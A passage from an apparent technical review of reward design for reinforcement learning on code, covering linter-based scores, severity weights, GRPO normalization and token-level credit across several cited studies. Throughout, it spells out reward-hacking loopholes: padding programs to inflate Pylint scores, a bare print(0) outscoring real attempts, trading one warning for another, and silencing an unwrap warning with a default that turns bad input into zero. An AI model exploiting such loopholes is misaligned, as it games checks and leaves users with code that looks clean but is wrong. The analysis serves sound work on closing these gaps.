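The model earns more reward by adding 20 statements that trigger no messages than by fixing all three warnings. The table assumes that each fix leaves the number of statements unchanged. The model could add statements by, for example, spreading a calculation over several assignments. If it shortens the 40-statement program to its original length, the score falls from 8.0 to 6.0, although the code is simpler and has no new faults.

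A test gate stops empty programs but not this kind of padding, because a padded program can still do everything the original did. Pylint limits functions to 50 statements by default, but exceeding the limit adds only one refactor message. With the same error and warnings, a function scores 8.4 at 50 statements, 8.2 at 51, and above 8.4 again by 57. The model can also avoid the limit by putting the extra statements in new functions. A better safeguard is to divide by a length the model cannot change, such as the number of statements in a reference solution.

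The lower bound of 0 hides differences between faulty programs. A program of 10 statements scores 0 with two errors, and further errors don't lower the score. A rollout group of short, faulty programs can therefore receive identical scores, and the model learns nothing from them. According to Pylint's documentation, the default formula had no lower bound before version 2.13.0, and users can still supply a formula that allows negative values. Removing the bound makes sense for training, because a program with four errors would then score lower than one with two. An empty file needs its own rule because it has no statements, so the formula would divide by zero.

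### Ranking failures by the stage they reach

A reward can avoid cascades if it depends on how far the program got rather than on the number of errors. An early example is CodeRL, a program-writing system from 2022, which used four levels: −1 if the program does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it runs but fails a test, and +1 if it passes every test. Two systems from 2026 use more levels.

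| Outcome | CodeRL | RLPF | SecureCodeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program in the response | −1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Does not compile or parse | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes | −0.6 | +0.05 | 0.2 |
| Runs but prints nothing | −0.3 | +0.10 | 0.4 |
| Prints wrong output | −0.3 | +0.10 | 0.6 |
| Passes some tests | −0.3 | +0.10 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Passes all tests | +1 | 0.15 to 1.26 | 1 |

The graded rewards differ in how much higher they score a program that compiles but prints a wrong answer than one that does not compile. The difference is 35% of the reward's range in CodeRL, 8% in RLPF and 60% in SecureCodeRL.

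In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to make programs faster. Each task supplies a slow but working program, and the model has to return a complete replacement. A correct replacement earns up to 1 point, based on how much of the speed gap between the slow program and an expert's version it closes. It earns another 0.16 for beating the slow program and 0.10 for matching the expert's version. Any correct program gets at least 0.15, so it always scores higher than a failed one.

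The experiment used 1,413 training tasks and 306 test tasks in six programming languages. Jing and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They also trained a model on a pass-or-fail reward for correctness, with no ladder and no credit for speed.

| Training reward | Correct programs, out of 306 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34 | 11.1% |
| Full RLPF reward | 167 | 54.6% |
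| Without the ladder for failures | 121 | 39.5% |
| Without the bonus for beating the slow program | 124 | 40.5% |
| Without the bonus for matching the expert | 122 | 39.9% |
| Pass-or-fail on correctness | 153 | 50.0% |

Removing the ladder lowered the share of correct programs by 15 percentage points, but this is limited evidence that the ladder helps. Removing either speed bonus lowered the share by about as much, although neither bonus affects the scores of failed programs. The pass-or-fail reward also has no ladder, and its result was within five points of the full reward's. Each variant was trained only once, so much of the difference between them could be chance. Jing and colleagues caution that these results cannot establish that each component is necessary.

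A closer comparison of the full reward and the pass-or-fail reward is also inconclusive. The RLPF model solved 34 tasks that the pass-or-fail model missed, and missed 20 that the pass-or-fail model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, and this calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. The ladder also did not clearly help with the early stages it was designed for. In one of the paper's tallies, 90 of the RLPF model's programs failed to compile or crashed, compared with 60 for the pass-or-fail model. Another tally gives 139 for the RLPF model, so these counts are somewhat uncertain.

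The pass-or-fail reward may have done well because the model passed often enough to learn from it. If every task had a starting success rate of 11.1%, about 61% of groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures. The tasks also give the model a working program, so returning it unchanged is already correct. Jing and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to code that matches the required replacement format and compiles. A graded reward might matter more on tasks where the model almost never succeeds, but this experiment does not test that.

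When every program in a group fails, GRPO can also give a small step on the RLPF ladder as much weight as a complete success. Suppose seven programs in a group of eight do not compile and get a reward of 0, while the eighth compiles but crashes and gets 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so the crashing program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. A correct program would get the same advantage if the other seven did not compile. If the best failure in the group is a program that returns a constant, the update makes that program more likely. The small steps have a small effect only when the group also contains a correct program, whose much higher reward raises the standard deviation.

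*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) bases its ladder on how programs fail. On programming-contest problems from APPS+, about 60% of failing programs printed wrong output and 25% printed nothing. A program that prints nothing may still have computed the right answer. The ladder gives such a program 0.4, compared with 0 for one with a syntax error.

The next step of the ladder sets the reward far too high. Any program that runs and prints something earns 0.6, whatever the task, so a program containing only `print(0)` earns more than a serious attempt that crashes, which gets 0.2. The ladder also gives nearly all wrong-output programs the same reward, even though they are the largest group of failures. It scores one differently only if it passes at least one test.

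The second part of the reward, a security score, widens the loophole. Sijwali and Saha give the ladder a weight of 0.6 and the security score a weight of 0.4. The security score is based on Bandit, a static analyzer that looks for security weaknesses in Python code. `print(0)` has none, so its total reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 out of 1. The security score doesn't require a working program either. In their evaluation, all 20 programs from the model before reinforcement learning counted as secure, although 11 were not valid Python.

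Their results come from a pilot with 20 prompts, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Model | Valid Python | Passed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| PPO-simple | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| PPO-fresh | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| PPO-continue | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

PPO-continue, which resumed training from PPO-simple, wrote more valid programs than the starting model, but the other two runs wrote fewer. The only sign of working code is one program that passed at least one test. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and leave the comparison with a pass-or-fail reward to future work. The average rewards they report also do not fit their ladder. The average before reinforcement learning is 0.40, which is what the security score alone contributes, but nine valid programs should have raised it to at least 0.45. The evaluation may have used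 only the share of tests passed, in which case its averages cannot show whether the model reached higher steps of the ladder.

All three ladders also give the same score to every program that does not compile. By the second tally in RLPF, this was the fate of 266 of the untrained model's 306 programs. At that rate, if all tasks were equally hard, about a third of groups of eight would contain nothing but compile failures, and the ladder would give GRPO nothing to compare. For these programs, the compiler's phases offer finer steps, and the count can separate programs that fail in the same phase. One possible formula is

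```
r = s + 1 / (1 + n)
```

where n is the number of errors and s is 0 for a parse error, 1 for an unknown name or a type error, 2 for a borrow-checker error, and 3 for a program that compiles. If a program has errors from several phases, the earliest one sets s. The four versions of `merge` then score 0.5, 1.2, 2.33 and 4, so every repair raises the reward. Because the second term is at most 0.5 for a program with errors, a long cascade can never push a program below one that failed in an earlier phase. An empty function also scores 4, so the steps for running the program and passing its tests still have to come above these.

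## Weighting by severity and trading one warning for another

Once a program compiles, its remaining diagnostics can range from a missing comment to a security hole. A plain count treats them alike, so a model that removes a security hole but adds three style warnings loses reward. Severity weights correct this by setting how much each finding counts relative to the others. The weights then determine which trades of one finding for another raise the reward, including some that make the program worse.

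### The weighted score

The severity-weighted score applied earlier to the opening function comes from codequal_analyzer, a Python library that Robeyns and Aitchison wrote for their experiment. It follows a list of code weaknesses from the Consortium for Information & Software Quality, a standards group, and combines existing tools with checks of their own:

| Area | Examples of findings | Tools |
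|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | overly complex functions, unused imports, missing documentation | Radon, Xenon, Vulture, Pylint |
| Security | shell commands open to injection, weak hash functions | Bandit, own checks |
| Performance | joining strings or reading files inside a loop | own checks |
| Reliability | ignored exceptions, endless loops, wrong types | mypy, own checks |

The library runs these checks in parallel, taking well under a second per program, and assigns each finding one of five severities. The severities have weights of 0.5, 1, 2.5, 5 and 10, from informational to critical. The quality score used earlier is 1/(1 + W), where W is the sum of the findings' weights.

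Because of this formula, the cost of a finding depends on what else is wrong with the program:

| Low-severity findings already present | Score | Cost of one more low finding | Cost of one critical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

As with the count-based score 1/(1 + n), removing the last few findings raises the score most. Adding a critical finding to a program with ten low ones lowers the score by 0.04, less than a tenth of the drop from adding a single low finding to a clean program.

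Quality counts for 50% of the total reward, tests for 30% and format for 20%, so a clean, well-formatted program can score 0.7 while failing every test. A well-formatted program that passes every test scores 0.5 + 0.5/(1 + W), which is less than 0.7 whenever W is above 1.5. Two low findings or one medium finding are enough to make the working program score lower than the clean one that fails every test.

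This reversal is possible only because quality has a larger weight than the tests. If the two weights were swapped, a fully correct program would score at least 0.7 and a clean one that fails every test would score 0.5. Smaller reversals would remain, since a clean program that passes 70% of its tests would score 0.85, while a program that passes all of them but has two low-severity findings would score 0.8.

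### What the training runs compared

Robeyns and Aitchison found that the problems in common coding benchmarks were too simple to separate well-written solutions from badly written ones. They therefore used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 200 Python problems, each with tests and a poor starting program to improve. One starting program converts category names to hash codes for no reason and opens a log file that it never closes.

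They trained each of three small models with GRPO twice, once with the quality score in the reward and once without it. The table compares the two trained versions of each model on held-out problems, so it doesn't show how either version differs from the model before training.

| Model | Quality, trained without the score | Quality, trained with it | Tests passed, trained without the score | Tests passed, trained with it |
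|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

The quality score rose for all three models, as expected, since the same library supplies both the reward and the measurement. The share of tests passed is more informative because it is calculated without the quality score. That share rose for Qwen, barely changed for Llama and fell by more than a quarter for OLMo. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness did not suffer, but the OLMo result does not fit that conclusion.

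OLMo is the smallest of the three and the worst at passing tests, so writing clean but wrong code could raise its reward the most. Yao and colleagues' smallest model also lost the most correctness when they rewarded it only for clean reports. However, Robeyns and Aitchison report no repeated runs. Qwen's gain of 0.123 is larger than OLMo's loss of 0.088, and nothing in the reward obviously explains it, so both changes could be due to chance.

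The paper also lists a total reward for each model, but the separate scores are a safer basis for comparison because the totals do not seem to follow a single formula. For example, the OLMo model trained without the quality score has a total of 0.410, although its test and quality scores alone should contribute 0.487.

The human ratings described earlier support the Qwen result, since all the rated programs came from the two Qwen versions. The 78.6% preference has a 95% confidence interval of 71.6% to 84.3%.

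### Which trades raise the reward

Suppose an edit removes finding i and introduces findings j₁ to jₘ. The weighted sum changes by the weights of the new findings minus the weight of the old one, so the reward rises whenever

```
w_i > w_j₁ + ... + w_jₘ
```

This rule holds for both −W and 1/(1 + W), because both rise whenever W falls. A fault the tool cannot detect has zero weight, so introducing one does not lower the reward.

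The program improves only if the removed fault did more harm than the new ones. A severity-weighted reward rises in the same cases if its weights match the actual harm, but weights are set per rule or severity level, and the harm a fault does depends on the program.

Suppose an analyzer rates any use of MD5, an old and insecure hash function, as critical, and a program uses MD5 to store passwords. The model switches to a secure method but introduces three low-severity findings for a vague name, an overlong line and a missing comment. W falls from 10 to 3, and the quality score correctly rises from 0.09 to 0.25. A plain count of findings would have risen from one to three, which would have lowered the reward.

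Another program uses MD5 only to find duplicate photos, where MD5's weakness hardly matters. The model replaces it with a checksum that adds up the bytes in each file, and the new code has the same three low-severity findings. The score again rises from 0.09 to 0.25. But two different photos can have the same sum, so the program may now delete a photo that has no duplicate.

Tests might catch this, but under Robeyns and Aitchison's formula the trade adds 0.08 to the total reward, as much as passing 26% of the tests. The model would still earn a higher total reward if the edit broke a quarter of them.

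The weights also allow the opposite trade if there are enough low findings. An edit that removes eleven low findings and adds one critical finding lowers W from 11 to 10.

The other case needs no new finding at all. In Rust, converting text to a number can fail, and calling `unwrap` on the result stops the program if it does. Clippy, Rust's standard collection of extra lints, has an optional rule against `unwrap`. A model can satisfy the rule by supplying a default value:

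```rust
let price: u32 = text.parse().unwrap();      // before: stops on bad input
let price: u32 = text.parse().unwrap_or(0);  // after: bad input becomes 0
```

If the text is "12x", the original program stops, while the new one sells the item for nothing. If Clippy's warning was the only finding and had low severity, the quality score rises from 0.5 to 1. Tests that use only valid prices pass either way. A better repair would return the error to the calling code. It would get the same score but is harder to write, because it might require changing the function's return type and every place that calls it.

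A pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for trading one reported finding for another, because the report contains a finding both before and after the edit. It does reward the silent default, because that edit removes the last warning.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, several of which found similar trades. In one user study, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that satisfied CodeQL, a widely used analyzer. In another study, where a model repeatedly revised code, adding a static-analysis check raised the rate of hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%. The rules did not detect when the model removed defensive code. Some prompts asking for secure code changed the mix of weaknesses, or replaced high-severity findings with low-severity ones, without reducing the total. These studies prompted models or had them revise code, so they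 show that such trades happen but not that training on a weighted score makes them more common.

One pair of programs in Robeyns and Aitchison's paper looks like a trade of this kind. The task is to choose a sorting method based on how many pairs of items are out of order. The program from the model trained without the quality score imports a hashing library and never uses it. The program from the model trained with the score replaces the unused import with an unused hash, which it computes with MD5, a weak hash function.

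The reward probably did not teach the model to do this, because codequal_analyzer also checks for weak hash functions, and a weak hash is likely to weigh more than an unused import. The other program also has a worse fault, which a style or security check would miss. It sorts the list before counting out-of-order pairs, so the count is always zero.

### How GRPO changes the weights

GRPO normalizes scores within each rollout group, which can remove the size of a weight altogether. Suppose a group contains only two distinct scores, a and b, with a the higher, and a share p of the programs has score a. The mean is b + p(a − b), and the standard deviation is (a − b) × sqrt(p(1 − p)). When the formula divides by the standard deviation, the gap a − b cancels, which leaves the same advantages as for a pass-or-fail reward. Only the order of the two scores survives, as the following groups of four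 show:

| Group | Scores | Advantage of each clean program | Advantage of the other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean, one with an informational finding | 1, 1, 1, 0.67 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Three clean, one with a critical finding | 1, 1, 1, 0.09 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The critical finding has 20 times the weight of the informational one, but both programs receive the same penalty.

When a group has three or more distinct scores, the weights affect how far apart the programs' advantages are, but often only slightly. For example, in a group with one clean program, one with a low-severity finding and one with a critical finding, the advantages are +1.26, −0.08 and −1.18. If the critical weight were 5 instead of 10, they would be +1.30, −0.16 and −1.14. In Robeyns and Aitchison's experiment, the scores also varied with test results, so groups with only two distinct scores may have been uncommon.

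Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, keeps some of the difference in severity. In the table's two groups, the program with a finding would get an advantage of −0.25 if the finding is informational and −0.68 if it is critical. The ratio is only 2.7 because the reward 1/(1 + W) compresses the weights. A reward of −W would keep the weights' ratio of 20.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for rewards that add up several goals. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail goals and two programs per group. If one program meets neither goal, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one or both. Leaving out the standard deviation separates these cases but adds few further distinctions in larger groups. In the paper's experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with that variant to call external tools matched the gains in correct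 calls but failed to learn the required format.

Adding up the weighted findings before normalizing also hides their number and severity. One high-severity finding gives W = 5, and so do two medium ones or five low ones. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write image captions, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish outputs with equal weighted totals. A model can therefore switch between these combinations without changing its reward.

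### Training on several metrics at once

The closest available evidence on whether a gain in one metric costs another comes from an early experiment with model-written tests. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, trained a version of OpenAI's Codex to write tests for methods in C#, a language similar to Java. Their method, RLSQM, uses a static analyzer to check each test for four properties:

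- The test contains an assertion, a statement that checks a result.
- It calls the method it is supposed to test.
- It does not repeat the same assertion twice in a row.
- It contains no conditional logic or exception handling, which makes tests harder to maintain.

When they trained on a single property, a test with a syntax error got −1, a valid test without the property got 0, and a valid test with the property got 1. When they trained on several properties at once, they added the points for each. A test that calls the method but checks nothing then gets the same credit as one that checks something but never calls the method. They also tried training on one property and then another. In each case, a second model learned to predict these scores and supplied the reward during training.

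The table gives the percentage of tests with each feature. The first two features are desirable and the last two are not.

| Properties rewarded | Has an assertion | Calls the method | Repeats an assertion | Has conditionals or exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, all methods) | 69.2 | 63.4 | 2.26 | 2.31 |
| Only the property in that column | 92.8 | 90.9 | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| No repeats, then assertions | 97.4 | 90.4 | 2.78 | 0.29 |
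| No repeats, then no conditionals | 94.5 | 89.9 | 2.40 | 0.22 |
| Method call + no conditionals | 96.5 | 90.8 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Assertion + method call + no conditionals | 88.0 | 76.1 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| All four | 89.8 | 84.7 | 1.19 | 0.21 |

The second row combines four models, each trained on one property. The original model's figures cover the whole dataset, while the others cover only methods held out from training.

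The clearest loss was in repeated assertions. Training against them reduced their rate to 1.35%, but further training on any of the other three properties brought it back up to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The model seems to have lost the improvement once the reward no longer covered repeated assertions. Improvements on the other three properties mostly lasted through a second stage of training.

Compared with training on each property alone, rewarding two properties together improved 6 of the 12 rewarded properties and worsened the other 6. Rewarding three together improved 4 of 9 and worsened 5.

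Not all of these losses are trades. Rewarding method calls and the absence of conditionals produced assertions in 96.5% of tests. Adding a reward for assertions lowered that figure to 88.0% and worsened the other two rewarded properties, so no rewarded property improved in exchange. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest that training got stuck at a fairly high total reward before finding better tests. They also point out that the properties overlap. In their data, 34% of calls to the tested method occur inside an assertion, so rewarding one property can raise the other.

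These results probably understate how much improving one metric can worsen another, because Steenhoek and colleagues saved the version of the model with the best total across the metrics. That tends to exclude versions that improved on one property but got worse on another. They chose this method because, without a check during training, the model sometimes wrote only empty tests or ignored every property except the one in the reward.

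The metrics can also miss a useless test. For example, a test that calls the method and then asserts that true is true has all four properties but checks nothing. Steenhoek and colleagues did not measure whether the tests ran, passed or covered more code.

### What the published scores can hide

Measuring warning substitution directly would require counting each type of finding on the same tasks before and after training, and using a second tool to look for faults the first one misses. Neither Robeyns and Aitchison nor Steenhoek and colleagues did this. Robeyns and Aitchison publish only average quality scores, and Steenhoek and colleagues report rates that do not show whether the same test lost one property and gained another. Yao and colleagues report the share of clean programs, which cannot show substitution either because it groups together all programs with findings.

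An average score can rise while serious findings become more common. Without the quality reward, Qwen averaged 0.766, a score it would get if 47% of its programs had one low-severity finding and the rest had none. With the reward, it averaged 0.878, which could mean that 13% of its programs had one critical finding and the rest had none. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the human ratings make it less likely, but the published scores do not rule it out.

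The gap is common in this field. Of the 124 studies in Kadam's review that trained models to write better code, only 15 measured a quality other than those they targeted. The problem is likely to grow as rewards cover more kinds of findings. For example, the static-checking reward in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) covers findings ranging from undefined names and unreachable code to unused imports and style.

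### Ways to stop bad trades

One remedy is to rank findings strictly by severity, so that the program with fewer critical findings always scores higher and lower severities only break ties. Removing any number of low-severity findings then cannot make up for adding a critical one.

Very large weights are a poor way to get this order under GRPO. Suppose a low finding weighs 1, a critical one weighs 1,000, and the reward is −W. If four programs have no findings, one low, five low and one critical, respectively, their advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.57 and −1.73. The first three advantages are almost identical, as they are under a plain count when one program has a long cascade of errors. Using each program's rank as its reward instead gives +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

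However, strict ordering makes wrong severity labels more harmful. A model could raise its reward by introducing a hundred low-severity findings to remove one false alarm labeled medium severity.

Liu and colleagues recommend a related approach for goals that differ in difficulty. They found that a model often pursues the easier goal even when the harder one has a larger weight. They got better results by giving credit for the easier goal only after the model reached a set score on the harder one. For code, the reward could give credit for removing low-severity findings only if no critical ones remain and the program passes its tests.

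A cap limits how much any one rule can contribute to W. If at most three findings per rule count, eleven copies of the same low finding contribute 3 instead of 11, and trading them for a critical finding no longer lowers W. But copies beyond the cap add nothing to W, so a model that reduces 20 copies to 10 gets no credit. Eleven low findings from eleven different rules would also still outweigh a critical one.

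Another option is to score each type of finding separately. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalizes each score within the rollout group, multiplies the results by their weights, adds them up, and rescales the totals across the whole training batch. In the earlier groups with three clean programs, the program with a critical finding would now get 20 times the penalty of the one with an informational finding, because the weights apply after the group normalization. But the normalization can also remove the effect of the number of findings. If only one program in a group has unused imports, it gets the same penalty whether it has one or ten.

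Separate scores also do not prevent trades, because GDPO still adds the scores together. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes this criticism and warns that conflicting goals can still interfere with each other during training.

The strictest remedy is to reject any edit that introduces a new type of finding. This requires an earlier version to compare with, such as the starting programs in Robeyns and Aitchison's problems. The rule blocks the bad MD5 trade, but also the good one, because the secure password code came with three new style warnings. It would also reject repairs that let the compiler reach a later phase and report existing problems. A milder version would reject an edit only if it introduces a finding at least as severe as the one it removes.

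The table shows which trades raise the reward under each design. The eleven low findings all come from the same rule, and the `unwrap` warning is the program's only finding.

| Design | One critical finding becomes three low ones | Eleven low findings become one critical | `unwrap` becomes a silent default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | no | no | yes |
| Count | no | yes | yes |
| Weighted sum | yes | yes | yes |
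| Strict order of severity | yes | no | yes |
| At most three findings per rule | yes | no | yes |
| Separate scores per type | depends on the group | depends on the group | yes |
| No new types of finding | no | no | yes |

For repairing code, a strict order of severity with a test gate looks like the best general choice, provided someone has checked the severity labels for false alarms. None of the designs catches the silent default, because the analyzer reports nothing after the edit. Catching it requires a test with an invalid price, a second analyzer or a human reviewer.

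Some evidence suggests that a test gate helps. Kadam describes a repair loop by Blyth and colleagues that gave GPT-4o the most severe findings first and rejected any revision that failed a test or worsened the overall score. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with Bandit findings fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%. The loop revised programs without training the model, so the result shows only that the gate and the severity weights can work together.

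Kadam also trained two open Gemma models from Google in three ways that used both tests and analyzers, including GRPO with a reward for passing the tests without any analyzer findings. He compared these with a simpler method that generates several programs and uses tests and analyzer findings to choose the best. Training was clearly better only at reducing the number of issues the analyzers reported. The gains did not extend to code simplicity, readability as rated by other models, or security tests that ran the programs.

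## Assigning the penalty to the lines a diagnostic names

Counts and severity weights determine the size of a penalty, but GRPO still applies it to every token in the program. A diagnostic also includes a location, so a training script can penalize only the tokens there. This line-level credit helps only if the model made its mistake at that location.

### From a location to a token penalty

Suppose a program has 60 tokens and one faulty line of six. If the program's advantage is −1, GRPO gives all 60 tokens −1, so 90% of the penalty falls on correct code. Line-level credit works as follows:

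1. The training script reads the line and columns of each diagnostic from the tool's machine-readable report.
2. It finds the tokens in that range by comparing positions in the text. If the model wrote an explanation before the code, the script has to adjust the line numbers first.
3. It gives those tokens a penalty.
4. It leaves the other tokens at zero or gives them the program's overall advantage.

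| Scheme | Each token on the faulty line | Each other token | Total | Share on the faulty line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | −1 | −1 | −60 | 10% |
| Named line only | −1 | 0 | −6 | 100% |
| Named line only, rescaled | −10 | 0 | −60 | 100% |
| Rescaled line penalty plus whole program | −11 | −1 | −120 | 55% |

Rescaling multiplies the line's penalty by the ratio of the program's length to the line's length, here 60/6. Without rescaling, a fault on a short line would barely affect training.

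A program's GRPO advantage can be positive even when the program has a warning, so the script should not simply move that advantage to the named line. Under the count-based reward, Program B from the first rollout group had one warning and an advantage of +0.23 because other programs in the group scored lower. Putting that advantage on the line with the warning would make the warning more likely.

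### Errors with and without a line

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, sorted Python errors by whether a single line could be blamed:

| Category | Examples | Penalized tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Line | undefined name, wrong type, index out of range, most syntax errors | the line Python names |
| Global | time limit exceeded, endless recursion, code cut off at the length limit | the whole program |
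| Ignore | unclosed triple quotes, wrong indentation | none |

Errors in the first two categories get a penalty of −0.3. For line errors, RLTF rescales this penalty as in the table above, so each token on the faulty line of the 60-token program gets −3. Errors in the last category get no location-based penalty because they have many possible causes. RLTF adds the location-based penalty to a whole-program reward and a reward for the share of tests passed.

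Liu and colleagues trained the 770-million-parameter CodeT5 on programming-contest problems from APPS, the dataset from which APPS+ was later built. The table shows the percentage of the 5,000 test problems the model solved as they added each part of the reward.

| Training | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.30 | 3.39 | 17.80 |
| + whole-program reward | 1.37 | 3.50 | 18.31 |
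| + penalty by error type and line | 1.41 | 3.67 | 19.32 |
| + reward for share of tests passed | 1.45 | 3.78 | 19.92 |

With one attempt, the location-based penalty added 0.04 percentage points, or two solved problems. With 1,000 attempts, it added about 50 solved problems, more than either of the other rewards. The size of the penalty mattered little in a separate comparison, where the one-attempt score was 1.31% with no penalty and between 1.36% and 1.40% with penalties from −0.1 to −0.5.

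These results do not show how much of the gain came from placing the penalty on the lines a diagnostic names. The added penalty also covers global errors, and no run spread the same extra penalty evenly over the program, so the gain could come partly from punishing errors more heavily.

### Leaving out code that never ran

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used test execution instead of error locations to choose which tokens to train on. If no test reaches a program's `else` branch, the test results contain no information about that branch. StepCoder therefore computes the update only from tokens that ran, and gives those tokens CodeRL's four-level reward.

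StepCoder also uses a curriculum. The model starts by completing the last part of a reference solution, then has to write more and more of it, until it writes the whole program. Dou and colleagues trained a DeepSeek-Coder model with 6.7 billion parameters using PPO and tested each part on APPS+:

| Training | Problems solved, 1 attempt |
|---|---|
| PPO | 31.7% |
| RLTF | 32.7% |
| PPO, executed code only | 34.6% |
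| PPO with the curriculum | 35.5% |
| Both (StepCoder) | 36.1% |

Excluding unexecuted code added 2.9 percentage points to plain PPO but only 0.6 points, or about 11 of roughly 1,840 test problems, when training already used the curriculum. The method cannot narrow down the source of a compile error, because none of the program runs, and it excludes nothing when the tests reach every line.

### Turning several signals into token rewards

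Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, extended token-level rewards to static analysis. Each token t gets a weighted sum:

```
R_t = λ_syntax × R_syntax(t) + λ_lint × R_lint(t) + λ_KL × R_KL(t) + task-specific terms
```

The KL term penalizes drifting from the reference model. The other signals in the general Python experiment are:

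| Signal | Weight | Tokens that receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax, from a modified version of SynCode | 0.1 | tokens that violate Python's grammar |
| Findings from Ruff, a Python linter | 0.1 | the tokens responsible for the finding |
| Similarity to a reference program's data flow | 0.1 | not specified |
| Unit tests | 0.7 | all code tokens equally |

SynCode normally prevents a model from writing invalid syntax. Here it checks each token as the model writes it and flags those that break the grammar. Ruff needs the complete program, so the training code runs it afterward and maps its findings back to the text. Test results make up the largest part of the reward but do not identify a faulty line, so the training code spreads that part evenly over the code and gives none of it to any surrounding explanation.

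PPO's second network, the critic, predicts the reward still to come at each point in the program. PPO calculates a token's advantage by comparing the rewards from that token onward with the critic's predictions. A penalty on line 8 can therefore also lower the advantages of tokens on lines 1 to 7.

In principle, this lets a good critic find the cause of an error. For example, the opening Rust function has the wrong type on line 7, but the compiler reports the error on line 8. If the critic has learned that writing `isize` there usually leads to an error, its prediction drops as soon as the model writes it. That drop gives `isize` a negative advantage before the compiler's penalty arrives. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues do not report whether their critic learned such patterns. Their pseudocode adds the scores into one total per program and does not show how findings map to tokens.

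Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct was trained on 5,000 Python tasks. Its success rate rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, and from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+, which has more tests per problem.

In a second experiment, the model wrote programs for a simulated robot, and feedback from the simulator, weighted at 0.8, replaced the tests and data-flow score. Across 80 tasks, Python errors fell from 77 to 11, and solved tasks rose from 0 to 14. Simulation errors rose from 3 to 28, as expected when more programs get far enough to run. The untrained 7-billion-parameter version of the model solved 30 tasks, and a version that other researchers had trained for robot programming solved 31.

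None of these baselines isolates the effect of token-level rewards. Doing so would require a run with the same signals and weights but a single reward at the end of the program. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues claim that their token rewards speed up learning considerably, but say that ablation studies are still needed. They also list the effect of program length on the reward as an open problem.

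The starting score on MBPP is also surprisingly low. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) lists 69.2% for the same model without further training, which is higher than the model's score here after training. The evaluations may differ in their prompts or in how they extract code from the response, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in a format the evaluation script can read.

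### How much the right location adds

The clearest evidence comes from program repair. In *BoostAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software projects. One reward model scores the whole patch, and another divides that score among the edited lines. The second model learned mostly from stack traces, which list the function calls that were active when a test failed. Edited lines on that call path counted as harmful, and unrelated edits counted as neutral.

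The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python projects, and Defects4J, which uses Java projects.

| How the patch's score reaches the tokens | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-patch score only | 38.3 | 19.2 |
| Spread evenly over tokens | 37.6 | 17.8 |
| Divided among larger blocks of changes | 39.1 | 21.3 |
| Divided among statements | 40.3 | 22.1 |
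| Divided among groups of edited lines | 40.7 | 24.8 |

Over three training runs, dividing the score among lines added 2.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.6. Spreading the score evenly did slightly worse than using the whole-patch score alone. Rewarding every token therefore does not seem to help unless the reward also distinguishes better code from worse.

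The quality of the locations mattered too. People agreed with 82% of the labels taken directly from stack traces and 64% of those based on rougher rules. Li and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points where stack traces gave a strong signal and 1.1 points where only the rougher rules applied.

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of the location more directly. When a program fails to compile or crashes, their method, EGCA, puts its whole advantage on the tokens at the reported location. With A for the program's advantage, the formula is

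```
a_t = A / (number of tokens in the span)   for tokens in the span
a_t = 0                                    for all other tokens
```

Only 8% of the programs in training failed this way. Another 35% ran but failed a test. For these, EGCA runs the program alongside a reference solution, and another language model finds the first point where the two behave differently. EGCA then assigns the advantage to the code at that point.

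Kumar and colleagues varied this target when training a 6.7-billion-parameter model. They tested the resulting models on MBPP and on HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems.

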